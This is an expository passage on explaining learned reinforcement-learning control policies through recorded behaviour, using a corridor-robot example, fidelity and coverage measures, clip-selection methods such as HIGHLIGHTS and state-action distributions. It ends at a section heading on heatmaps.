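# Explaining a learned control policy by describing its behaviour in words and plotting its states and actions

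## What it means to explain a policy by its behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent may meet. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) gives everyday examples. A robot vacuum cleaner's policy may include reversing at the top of the stairs, and a self-driving car's policy should include stopping while pedestrians cross. An engineer could read such rules if they were written by hand, but a learned policy is usually a neural network, a very large table of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers when the vacuum cleaner will reverse.

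One way to explain a learned policy is to study what the agent does instead of inspecting its network. An observer records many runs, looks for a pattern in the situations and actions, and describes it in words or pictures. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) gives a practical reason for this approach. Even people who can inspect a robot's control code may learn little from it about the robot's behaviour, particularly when statistical methods produced the code. Hayes and Shah's system described the policies of both hand-written and learned controllers and answered questions about them. The wider field is called explainable reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in and around it.

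### States, actions, rewards and a corridor robot

A hypothetical delivery robot moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. It starts in cell 1 with a high battery and moves one cell at a time. Each move turns a high battery low with probability 0.2, and a low battery stays low. The robot's policy is to move right when the battery is high and left when it is low. A run ends when the robot delivers its load by reaching cell 4, or when it returns to cell 1 with a low battery and the load undelivered.

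The *state* is the situation at one time step, made up of named quantities, or *features*. The corridor robot's state has two features, its cell and its battery level. The robot has to make a decision in only five combinations of these, because the run is already over when it is in cell 4, or in cell 1 with a low battery. Practical systems may have dozens of features, or a camera image instead, and many agents receive only part of the state, called an observation.

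An *action* here is a move left or right. The letter $\pi$ stands for the policy, so $\pi(s) = a$ means "in state $s$, take action $a$". Some policies are random and give each action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The corridor policy is not random, but the battery's behaviour is, so two runs from the same start can differ. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is the record of the states and actions in one run. One possible rollout is (cell 1 high, right), (cell 2 high, right), (cell 3 low, left), (cell 2 low, left), returned. It has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, since the battery must stay high on the first move and drop to low on the second.

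The designer of the task chooses the *reward*. Suppose that delivery earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The *return* from time $t$ is the sum of all later rewards,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Runs in the corridor are so short that $\gamma = 1$ will do.

$V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ when the agent follows its policy. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever the policy would have chosen, and then follows the policy. With the reward above, both are the chance of a delivery. From the starting state, the battery has to survive two moves, so $V^\pi$ is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

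| State | Policy's action | V | Q of left | Q of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, high | right | 0.64 | no such move | 0.64 |
| Cell 2, high | right | 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.80 |
| Cell 3, high | right | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Cell 2, low | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3, low | left | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In cell 3 with a low battery, the robot turns back, although one step to the right would have delivered the load for certain. (In cell 2, a single step right gains nothing, because the robot would turn back in cell 3.) If only deliveries count, turning back in cell 3 is a fault, and further training would tend to remove it, because training shifts a policy towards the action with the highest $Q$. Someone who also minds having a robot with a flat battery at the far end of the corridor would choose a different reward and get different values. In either case, a description of the policy has to report the left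 turn, because it describes what the robot does, whether or not that is sensible.

It helps to keep the columns of that table distinct. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes behaviour, which is the choice of action, from outcomes, such as the reward the agent goes on to collect, and from predictions, which are estimates of those outcomes. The paper found that earlier work often left unclear which of these it was explaining. Turning left in cell 3 is behaviour, returning home without delivering is an outcome, and the 0.80 in cell 2 is a prediction. An account of behaviour concerns the choice of action and uses $V$ and $Q$ mostly as aids, for instance to find the moments when that choice matters most.

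### One decision, the whole policy, and the network inside

Researchers call an explanation of a single decision local and a description of the whole policy global, a division that *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, presents as standard. "It turned back just now because its battery was low" is a local explanation of the robot's behaviour, while "It heads for cell 4 while its battery is high and comes back once the battery is low" is a global one. The local explanation is enough for someone who saw the robot turn, but only the global one settles what the robot does in cell 2 with a low battery and whether distance from home affects when it turns back.

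Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that summaries of long-term behaviour necessarily leave out detail, while explanations of single actions convey nothing about plans or subtasks. One sentence can describe the entire policy for the five-state corridor, but when there are millions of states, somebody has to decide what to leave out. Explanations of a stretch of behaviour, such as a few dozen steps, fall between the two and are surprisingly rare. Saulières counts 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences, and suspects that researchers carried over their habits from explaining classifiers, where there are no sequences to explain.

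None of these accounts has to include how the network arrives at its actions. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) borrows from neuroscience the idea of a level of analysis that describes what a system does, and what patterns its behaviour has, without committing to an algorithm. By contrast, other work studies the inside of the network. In the experiments of *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent normally follows the short, optimal route, but when the researchers altered its internal representations, it formed and carried out a plan for a longer one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The network failed on an enlarged level of 40 by 40 squares because its internal plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers adjusted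 the weights so that the plan carried further, the network solved the level.

An observer with only recorded games could have noticed that this network fails on large levels, and perhaps that the trouble starts when routes get long, but could not have seen that its plan was fading. Milani and colleagues make a related point about methods that replace a network's memory with a small, readable diagram of states and transitions. The agent acts as if it were following the diagram, but it doesn't do so internally. Similarly, a network could compute the corridor robot's one-sentence policy in many ways, and we can't tell which one it uses from its behaviour alone.

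### Faithfulness, plausibility, fidelity and coverage

An explanation is *plausible* when people find it convincing and *faithful* when it matches the policy. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning. A description of behaviour can also be faithful in a weaker sense, if it gets the policy's actions right. "The robot turns back when it gets too far from home" is plausible but wrong, because in cell 3 with a high battery the robot carries on.

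Jacovi and Goldberg warn against letting people judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Such an explanation could do harm in a courtroom, where a judge might accept it as the real reason for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that no explanation that simplifies can be perfectly faithful, so they prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. Six years later, there is still no agreed test.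 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next.

The modest sense is easier to measure. *Fidelity* is how often the actions that an explanation implies match those of the policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) computes it as a share of states,

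$$F = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\},$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy that the explanation implies and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two actions agree and 0 when they differ. *Coverage* is the share of states about which the explanation says anything at all. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) applies the same idea to single rules, dividing the number of test cases that satisfy a rule's conditions by the number of all test cases.

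The rule "the robot always moves right" covers all five decision states and matches the policy in three, so its fidelity is 60%. The rule "when the battery is high, the robot moves right" covers only those three states and matches the policy in all of them. Reporting coverage or fidelity alone would mislead, and coverage is easy to raise. In an example from *ExSum* (2022), a rule about positive words applied to 1.6% of the words in a collection of texts, and adding a catch-all rule raised the coverage of the rule set to 100%. Both figures also depend on how states are weighted. The formula weights them equally, but an analyst may prefer to weight each state by the time the agent spends in it. This requires the state-action distribution, which is the share of time steps the agent spends in each state taking each action.

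### Who asks, and what they ask

An operator works beside the agent or decides whether to act on its advice. After reading an explanation, the operator should be able to predict the agent's next moves and know when to step in. Beechey and colleagues ask whether an operator who cannot understand an agent's decisions should entrust it with a nuclear fusion reactor. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), the operator or expert uses sentences and rules drawn from past data to review an agent's recommendation before anyone carries it out.

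An engineer looks for faults, either before release, to confirm that the agent behaves as expected, or after an accident, to find out what went wrong. The engineer needs to know the particular states in which the policy does something unintended, such as cell 3 with a low battery. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call both uses debugging and contrast them with teaming, where people use explanations to coordinate with an agent as it works. They doubt that one explanation can serve everybody, because one that helps a researcher trace a fault may not help an end user trust the agent the right amount.

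Auditors, such as safety certifiers and accident investigators, have to reach a conclusion that others can check. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE that sets separate requirements for each group. At the lowest level for robots, investigators get a recording of the surroundings. Higher levels add a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, then the robot's main decisions, and then the reasons for them. Users start with a manual and, at higher levels, may get a button that answers "why did you just do that?" The published version, IEEE 7001-2021, has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. A higher level is not always better for every group. In a worked example, Winfield and colleagues specify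 a hospital vacuum cleaner whose users need no "why" button because it has so few behaviours, although investigators do need a log of its decisions.

People ask agents fairly stereotyped questions, so Hayes and Shah's system matched each question to a stock pattern. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) recounts that one pattern was "When do you [action]?", which starts from an action and looks for the states that go with it. For example, the corridor robot moves left when its battery is low. "What do you do when...?" starts from a condition and looks for the action. Winfield and colleagues imagine someone asking a care robot a question of this second type, "what would you do if I fell down?"

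To answer "Why didn't you do that?", we compare the actual state with states in which the policy does take the other action. For example, the robot in cell 3 did not move right because its battery was low, and with a high battery it would have. This answer does not claim that turning back was wise. Gyevnar and Towers turn the question into a test in which people pick the change that would alter an agent's choice. In their example, a soldier in a small grid world moves north to protect a villager from a skeleton. If the villager were three tiles nearer, the soldier would have time to attack the closest skeleton instead.

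The remaining question is what the agent will do next. From cell 3 with a low battery, it moves left twice and the run ends. From cell 2 with a high battery, it certainly moves right, but its following move is right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2, so an accurate answer has to include the battery. Gyevnar and Towers like this question as a test because it is easy to mark. They add that a correct guess about one step may reveal little when an agent takes hundreds or thousands of steps to reach its goal.

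An analyst first records rollouts, then plots the states the agent visited and the actions it took in them, and describes the pattern in words. The analyst then checks this description against the policy, and finally tests whether reading the description helps people understand the agent.

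## Recording behaviour and choosing which moments to examine

An analyst records rollouts by running the trained agent in its environment or a simulator and saving what happens at every step. All later plots and descriptions are based on these recordings, so they depend on where the runs start, how the agent picks its actions and how many runs there are. A few hundred runs are more than anyone will watch, so the analyst has to choose which moments to examine and show to others.

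### Setting up the recording

Runs should start in the states where the agent will start in use. The corridor robot sets off from cell 1 with a high battery, so its recordings should begin in that state. If somebody may also switch it on in cell 3 with a low battery, the analyst needs runs from that state too. The two sets are best stored separately, because mixing them would make low batteries look more common than they are.

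The analyst also has to choose between recording greedy and sampled actions. A greedy agent always takes the action it rates highest, while a sampling agent draws its action at random according to the policy's probabilities. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. During training, the agents chose actions partly at random to explore. The researchers then turned the randomness down to its minimum for 2,000 test games, which made the agents greedy. Greedy recordings are easier to read, but they can hide part of a policy. If a policy goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, a greedy recording shows it going left every time. The recording should therefore use whichever mode the agent will use once deployed, and the log should include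 the action probabilities if the policy has them.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, work with five items for each step: the state, the action, the state that followed, the reward and a flag for whether the run ended. Sequeira and Gervasio also keep the agent's estimates of $Q$ and $V$, and count how often it takes each action in each state and where that leads. The counts give an estimate of how the environment responds,

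$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times that led to $s'$. In 100 corridor runs, the robot moves right from cell 1 100 times and its battery goes low on about 20 of those moves, so the estimate comes out near the true 0.2. It is also worth saving the simulator's full state, so that the analyst can go back to a moment and try something else. Several of the methods below depend on this.

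Training produces a large log, but most of it comes from earlier versions of the policy. Early in training, the corridor robot may well have tried moving right from cell 3 with a low battery and delivered its load. A description based on that step would include something the finished robot never does. Topin and Veloso, who consider only policies that always give the same action in the same state, therefore check each logged step against the current policy and discard it if the policy would now act differently. The remaining actions are right, but the state counts are still misleading because the routes to those states came from earlier policies. We need fresh runs to measure how often the finished agent reaches them.

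Sequeira and Gervasio kept data from 2,000 training games as well as the test games, because the training data showed which situations were hard for the agents to learn. But they took the clips for viewers only from the test games, so that nobody would mistake exploration for a weakness of the finished agent.

### How many runs to record

Suppose that a situation occurs in a share $q$ of runs. One run misses it with probability $1-q$, and $N$ independent runs all miss it with probability

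$$(1-q)^N.$$

For $q$ = 1%, the chance of missing the behaviour is about 60% after 50 runs and 5% after 300. The corridor robot reaches cell 3 with a low battery in 16% of runs, so the chance of not seeing this in ten runs is $0.84^{10}$, or about 17%. An analyst who stopped at ten might never learn that the robot turns back one step from its goal. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes roughly $3/q$ runs, or about 3,000 for something that happens in one run in a thousand.

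These figures are for one situation. If 20 different situations each occur in 1% of runs, 300 runs will miss one of them on average. If the policy samples its actions, seeing a situation once is also weak evidence of how the agent behaves there, since it shows only one of the things the agent might do.

### Scoring a moment by what is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out that a recording of a self-driving car might include an hour in a traffic jam, and that people may give up on a long recording before anything important happens. Their method, also called HIGHLIGHTS, selects a few short clips instead. It scores each state by how much the choice of action matters there:

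$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

In this example with invented Q-values, a robot can move left, ahead or right. In an open hall, the values of these moves are 0.90, 0.92 and 0.88, so the score is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, and it hardly matters which way the robot goes. In a narrow doorway, the values are 0.10, 0.90 and 0.20, so the score is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and HIGHLIGHTS would show the doorway.

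The method goes through simulated runs one step at a time and keeps a fixed number of clips. When a state scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, the method replaces that clip with a new one showing the state and some steps before and after it for context. Amir and Amir simulated 50 games of a version of Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 steps each. Fifty games are enough to include common dangers, but by the formula above, they would probably miss a situation that arises in 1% of games.

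The highest-scoring states are often near-copies of one another, so Amir and Amir added a diversity step. Suppose the summary is full, with two clips of ghosts closing in on Pac-Man, scored 0.9 and 0.8, and one of Pac-Man near a power pellet, scored 0.5. Under the basic method, a third ghost scene with a score of 0.7 would replace the pellet clip. The diversity version compares the new scene only with the most similar clip, found for example by the distance between their lists of features, and replaces that clip if the new scene scores higher. The new ghost scene scores lower than both existing ghost clips, so it is left out and the pellet clip stays.

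In one study, 40 people watched clips of two Pac-Man agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the stronger agent. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random ones. In a second study, with 48 people, the diversity step helped further with the hardest pair, two agents of similar strength.

One weakness of the score is that it depends on the worst available action, even one that no sensible agent would consider. Amir and Amir acknowledge this and expect it to matter most when there are many actions to choose from. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, used a later variant that subtracts the second-largest Q-value instead of the smallest. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average, and call a state critical if

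$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a) > t,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold that the analyst sets. A third invented state, in which the robot is beside a staircase and only a left turn would be a disaster, shows how far the three scores can differ.

| State | Q of left, ahead, right | Largest minus smallest | Largest minus average | Largest minus second |
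|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hall | 0.90, 0.92, 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Narrow doorway | 0.10, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Beside a staircase | 0.10, 0.90, 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

HIGHLIGHTS gives the staircase and the doorway the same rank. In the last column, the staircase ranks below the open hall, which seems wrong if the aim is to reassure people that the robot will not fall down the stairs.

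Huang and colleagues also define critical states without Q-values, as states where the policy's action probabilities have low entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. With three actions, the entropy is 1.10 when all are equally likely and about 0.11 when one has probability 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. This definition works only if the policy acts randomly when the choice does not matter, so Huang and colleagues used a training method that rewards randomness. Without that reward, a policy may be so nearly deterministic that every state looks critical. They still found the Q-value definition more reliable.

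For their main study, they recorded 10,000 steps of each of two driving policies, sorted the most critical 10% into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. Sixty people saw these states, random states or a one-minute recording. Only those who saw the critical states chose to take control significantly more often from the worse policy. In principle, viewers can also notice when an important state is missing. For example, something is wrong with a car if stopping at a red light is not among its critical states. But people may not be very good at noticing such gaps. In a separate experiment with 72 people and the game Pong, showing a wrong action clearly lowered trust in the policy, but leaving out an important state did not.

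The Q-value scores also share a deeper problem because they use the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. With the true Q-values, cell 3 with a low battery gets the highest HIGHLIGHTS score in the corridor, 1 − 0 = 1. But a greedy robot would turn left there only if it wrongly estimated that left was at least as good as right, and a score computed from those estimates might miss the state an engineer most needs to see. Amir and Amir expect this problem especially with weak agents, and suggest pooling the scores of several agents.

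### Choosing examples that people can generalise from

A viewer who sees five clips has to guess what the agent does everywhere else. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, choose examples with that guess in mind. They look for the set $T$ of $k$ state-action pairs that solves

$$\max_{T,\ |T| = k} \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi\big),$$

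where $M$ is a model of how the viewer generalises, $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$ is the policy such a viewer would infer from the examples, and $\rho$ measures how similar it is to the real policy.

Suppose we can show only two corridor states. If we show cell 1 with a high battery and cell 2 with a low one, the viewer sees a right turn and a left turn but can't tell whether the cell or the battery made the difference. A better pair is cell 3 with a high battery and cell 3 with a low one. The cell is the same, so the difference must come from the battery, and a viewer who applies this to the other cells gets all five states right.

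Lage and colleagues tried two models of how a viewer predicts an agent's actions from examples. In the first (imitation learning), the viewer finds the most similar example and expects the same action. In the second (inverse reinforcement learning), the viewer infers the agent's goal and then predicts how the agent would pursue it. In simulations, examples chosen for one kind of viewer usually worked badly for the other.

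They then tested 147 people. In a task where an agent chose drugs for simulated HIV patients, 78% of participants described looking for similar cases. Those who saw examples chosen for that approach predicted 45% of the agent's actions, against 33% for those who saw the other set and 25% for guessing. On a grid of coloured tiles, the choice of examples made no difference (38% and 37%), but how people thought about the problem did. Those who said they had inferred a goal got 66% right and those who said they had compared tiles got 27%, although these groups had only 20 and 11 people. So examples that suit one viewer or task may not suit another. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) extends this work with a method that accounts for what the viewer already believes about the agent.

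### Ranking whole runs

Instead of single moments, an analyst can pick out entire runs. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply the HIGHLIGHTS score of each state by a second term and average the result over the run:

$$I_{\text{run}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R(s_t, a_t)\,\Delta Q(s_t).$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps in the run, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $\Delta Q$ is the HIGHLIGHTS score and $R$ is the second term. They tried several versions of $R$. The best one measured closeness to the goal as the value of the current state divided by the value of the final state.

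The difference was large in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The five runs that ranked highest on $\Delta Q$ alone all ran to the 1,000-step limit, with an average reward of 117. With the extra term, the top five averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207, which means successful landings. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, the two rankings selected runs of nearly the same length (70.0 and 68.8 steps). To explain why the agent took a particular path, the researchers returned to each state in the best run, forbade the original action and let the policy continue. In LunarLander, every alternative earned less reward than the original.

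This method finds an agent's best runs, which show what success looks like but aren't useful for finding faults. The recordings also came from all stages of training, so many show earlier policies. Runs from a fully trained agent are nearly equal in quality, and Clifford F and colleagues concede that ranking them reveals little.

### Moments where two agents disagree

Someone choosing between two agents, or checking what retraining has changed, needs clips that show where the policies differ. Two good agents may treat the same states as important and act identically in them, so separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries can look alike even if the agents differ elsewhere. Amitai and Amir therefore look for states in which the two policies choose different actions.

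Their algorithm runs one agent, the leader, and checks at each step what the second agent would do. When the two disagree, it lets the second agent act for a few steps, records where it ends up, and then resumes with the leader from the point of disagreement. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which states come up. Both agents act greedily throughout.

Many disagreements don't matter. Two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore score a disagreement by how far apart it leaves the agents after $h$ steps,

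$$\big|V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h})\big|,$$

where $s^{L}_{+h}$ and $s^{D}_{+h}$ are the states that the leader and the other agent have reached. $V$ is the sum of the two agents' valuations, after rescaling each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 so that neither dominates.

In one study, 74 people tried to pick the better of two Frogger agents. Those who watched disagreements did significantly better than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips, for all three pairs of agents. In a second study, 45 people judged which of two driving agents had more of some trait, such as a preference for the right-hand lane. Watching disagreements gave significantly better results for only one pair of agents, and that was largely luck, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of an agent with no special preference for the right-hand lane happened to show it only there.

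### How the selection shapes what viewers conclude

Such accidents can happen with any method that shows only a few clips. In the Frogger study, many participants thought the strongest agent was indecisive, and Amitai and Amir suspect this was because of a single clip of the frog leaping back and forth between logs. Amir and Amir found a similar problem when they showed people the first few moments of a recording. Participants who compared the weakest Pac-Man agent with the strongest did particularly badly, probably because the strongest took more risks early on. Participants' confidence often didn't match how well they had chosen, so people can't be relied on to notice when this happens.

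Importance scores also add a bias. They select moments when the agent could do much worse than its best option. Milani and colleagues note that this favours extreme behaviour. Such moments are useful to see when the stakes are high, but the clips do not show how they fit together, and in a complex environment the moments may be very far apart. A viewer who sees a robot at five dangerous doorways learns little about how it behaves in the open halls where it spends most of its day.

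Sequeira and Gervasio measured how much the choice of clips matters. They built three Frogger agents: a well-tuned one, one that could see cars from too far away and became overcautious, and one that had received such heavy penalties for falling into the river that it never crossed. Participants watched clips chosen by one of 11 criteria, such as the most or least frequent states, or the states with the highest or lowest value compared with their neighbours (high and low points). They then said where in the game each agent spent its time, and their answers were scored for error from 0 (identical to the truth) to 1 (as different as possible). For the agent that feared water, the error was 0.03 with clips of low points and 0.60 with clips of high points. For the well-tuned agent, it was 0.45 with low points and 0.09 with high points. No criterion worked best for all three agents.

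Showing only good moments or only bad ones can therefore mislead viewers, and an analyst can't know in advance which will. A sensible summary mixes high-scoring moments with some of the agent's most frequent states, and shows how often each occurs so that viewers don't mistake a rare emergency for typical behaviour. Amir and Amir make a similar recommendation, although their own clips didn't include these frequencies.

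### Steering the agent into unfamiliar states

However carefully an analyst chooses clips, they can only show states that the agent visited. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tried to overcome this limit by adding a separate exploration policy. The agent starts as usual, and at a random point the exploration policy takes over and moves it to another part of the environment. The agent's own policy then resumes, and viewers watch what it does from there. Placing the agent directly in a random state would be simpler, but that state might be impossible to reach.

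The researchers used a grid world with four connected rooms and an agent that had learned to find its goal from one of them. The exploring policy was a hand-written program that picked a reachable cell at random and went to it. Each participant watched ten clips and answered ten questions. One group saw random runs from the training room, another saw runs containing the agent's lowest-entropy states, and a third saw the steered runs.

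In the first task, the agent started in a new room where it usually failed, and participants had to pick out its real behaviour from three videos. People who had watched steered runs were right 36% of the time, compared with 15% for low-entropy states and 4% for random runs, with ten people in each group. The improvement was statistically significant, but guessing would give 33%, so people learned very little from the steered runs. The advantage of those runs was that they did not mislead people. The other two groups had never seen the agent in the new room, and people who had watched only successes probably chose the false video of an agent that always succeeded.

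In the second task, participants predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from each of the four rooms. The three groups scored 69%, 64% and 63%, with no significant difference. Frost and colleagues do not isolate the reason, but the task's design may explain it. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one room, so a participant who always answered "fail" would have scored 75% if the questions were spread evenly. One agent failed even in the room where the ordinary clips began, so people who watched it fail there could guess correctly about most of the other rooms without seeing them. The researchers point to their participants, who were online workers with little time and probably little experience of such agents. Many seemed to assume that an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere, a belief the steered clips should have corrected.

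## Plotting visited states and chosen actions

A plot can use every recorded step, not just the handful of moments shown in clips, so it shows where the agent spends its time and what it does there. Most of these plots are based on the state-action distribution.

### Calculating the distribution

For a task that ends, we start with $\eta(s)$, the expected number of visits to state $s$ in one run. A run visits a state either because it starts there or because it arrives from another state, so

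$$\eta(s) = h(s) + \sum_{\bar s} \eta(\bar s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid \bar s)\, P(s \mid \bar s, a),$$

where $h(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s \mid \bar s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $\bar s$ leads to $s$. Dividing by the expected length of a run gives the state-action distribution,

$$d(s,a) = \frac{\eta(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} \eta(s')}.$$

The corridor robot starts every run in cell 1 with a high battery and never returns to that state, so it visits that state exactly once. The battery survives the first move with probability 0.8, so the robot makes 0.8 visits on average to cell 2 with a high battery, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to cell 3 with a high battery. The battery fails on the second move in 16% of runs, which gives 0.16 visits to cell 3 with a low battery. The robot reaches cell 2 with a low battery either because the battery fails on the first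 move (0.2) or because the robot turns back in cell 3 (0.16), which gives 0.36 visits in total. Adding the visits to all five states gives an average run of 2.96 steps.

| State | Action | Expected visits per run | Share of steps | Share with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, high | right | 1 | 33.8% | 58.1% |
| Cell 2, high | right | 0.8 | 27.0% | 23.3% |
| Cell 3, high | right | 0.64 | 21.6% | 9.3% |
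| Cell 2, low | left | 0.36 | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Cell 3, low | left | 0.16 | 5.4% | 2.3% |

The last column uses a discounted version of the distribution. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, define the occupancy of a state-action pair as

$$\mu_\gamma(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{S_t = s, A_t = a\}\right],$$

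so a visit at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit. With $\gamma = 1$ this is the ordinary expected number of visits. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the robot's second step counts half as much as its first and its third step a quarter as much. Theorists like the discounted version because multiplying it by the rewards and adding up gives the expected discounted return. As a picture of behaviour it is misleading, because it makes early steps look more common than they are. The corridor robot spends a third of its steps in the starting state, but the discounted figure is 58%. A plot should therefore use undiscounted shares unless there is a reason not to, and its caption should give the value of $\gamma$.

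Some tasks never end. For an agent that runs indefinitely, *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) uses the long-run average,

$$x(s,a) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_T(s,a)]}{T},$$

where $N_T(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ during its first $T$ steps. This limit does not always exist. If a cleaning robot spent one hour in the kitchen, ten in the hall, a hundred in the kitchen and so on, its kitchen share would swing up and down forever. Where the limit does exist, it may depend on where the agent started. The paper shows that the start makes no difference in "unichain" environments, in which every fixed policy ends up circulating within a single set of states.

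### Estimating the shares from recordings

With recorded runs, we replace the expected visits with counts and estimate $d(s,a)$ as $n(s,a)/n$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps on which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $n$ is the total number of steps. A hundred corridor runs should contain about 296 steps, 16 of them in cell 3 with a low battery. We pool the steps from all runs before dividing, because averaging each run's percentages would give short runs as much weight as long ones and raise the starting state's share from 33.8% to 35.3%.

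Error bars need more care because the steps within a run depend on one another. Suppose a robot spends each 1,000-step run entirely in one of two rooms, chosen at random. Ten runs contain 10,000 steps but only ten independent observations of which room the robot occupies. The standard error of each room's share of the steps is therefore about 16 percentage points, whereas treating all 10,000 steps as independent would give half a point.

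Resampling whole runs accounts for the dependence between steps. We draw $N$ runs at random, with replacement, from the $N$ recorded runs, recalculate the shares, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The error bar spans the middle 95% of the results. For 100 corridor runs, the share of left moves is 17.6%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Assuming that steps are independent gives 2.2, which is too low. That assumption can also overstate the error. Every run visits the starting state exactly once, so the standard error of that state's share is 0.7 points, but the formula for independent steps gives 2.7.

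Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) ran a similar check in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*. They recorded 200 runs of each agent, drew random sets of 10, 25, 50 or 100 whole runs, and looked at how much their comparisons between agents changed from one draw to the next.

Resampling cannot measure the uncertainty about a state that is missing from the recordings. The state will also be missing from every resampled set, so its error bar will have zero width. By the calculation in the previous section, if 100 runs contain no visit to a state, we can conclude only that it probably occurs in fewer than 3% of runs.

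### Getting the policy back from the counts

Dividing the share of a state-action pair by the share of its state recovers the policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}.$$

The robot moves left from cell 3 with a low battery in 5.4% of all steps and never moves right from that state, so its probability of moving left there is 5.4/5.4 = 1. For a state that the robot never visited, the formula gives 0/0, and any behaviour there would fit the data equally well. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes the standard form of this result, in which the policy on unreachable states is arbitrary.

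States with only a few visits are nearly as uncertain as unvisited ones. If an agent turned left on all three of its visits to a state, the formula gives turning left a probability of 1, but a policy that goes left 70% of the time would produce three left turns about a third of the time. It helps to print the number of visits next to the action and leave unvisited states grey.

### Heatmaps and the feature that is missing from them

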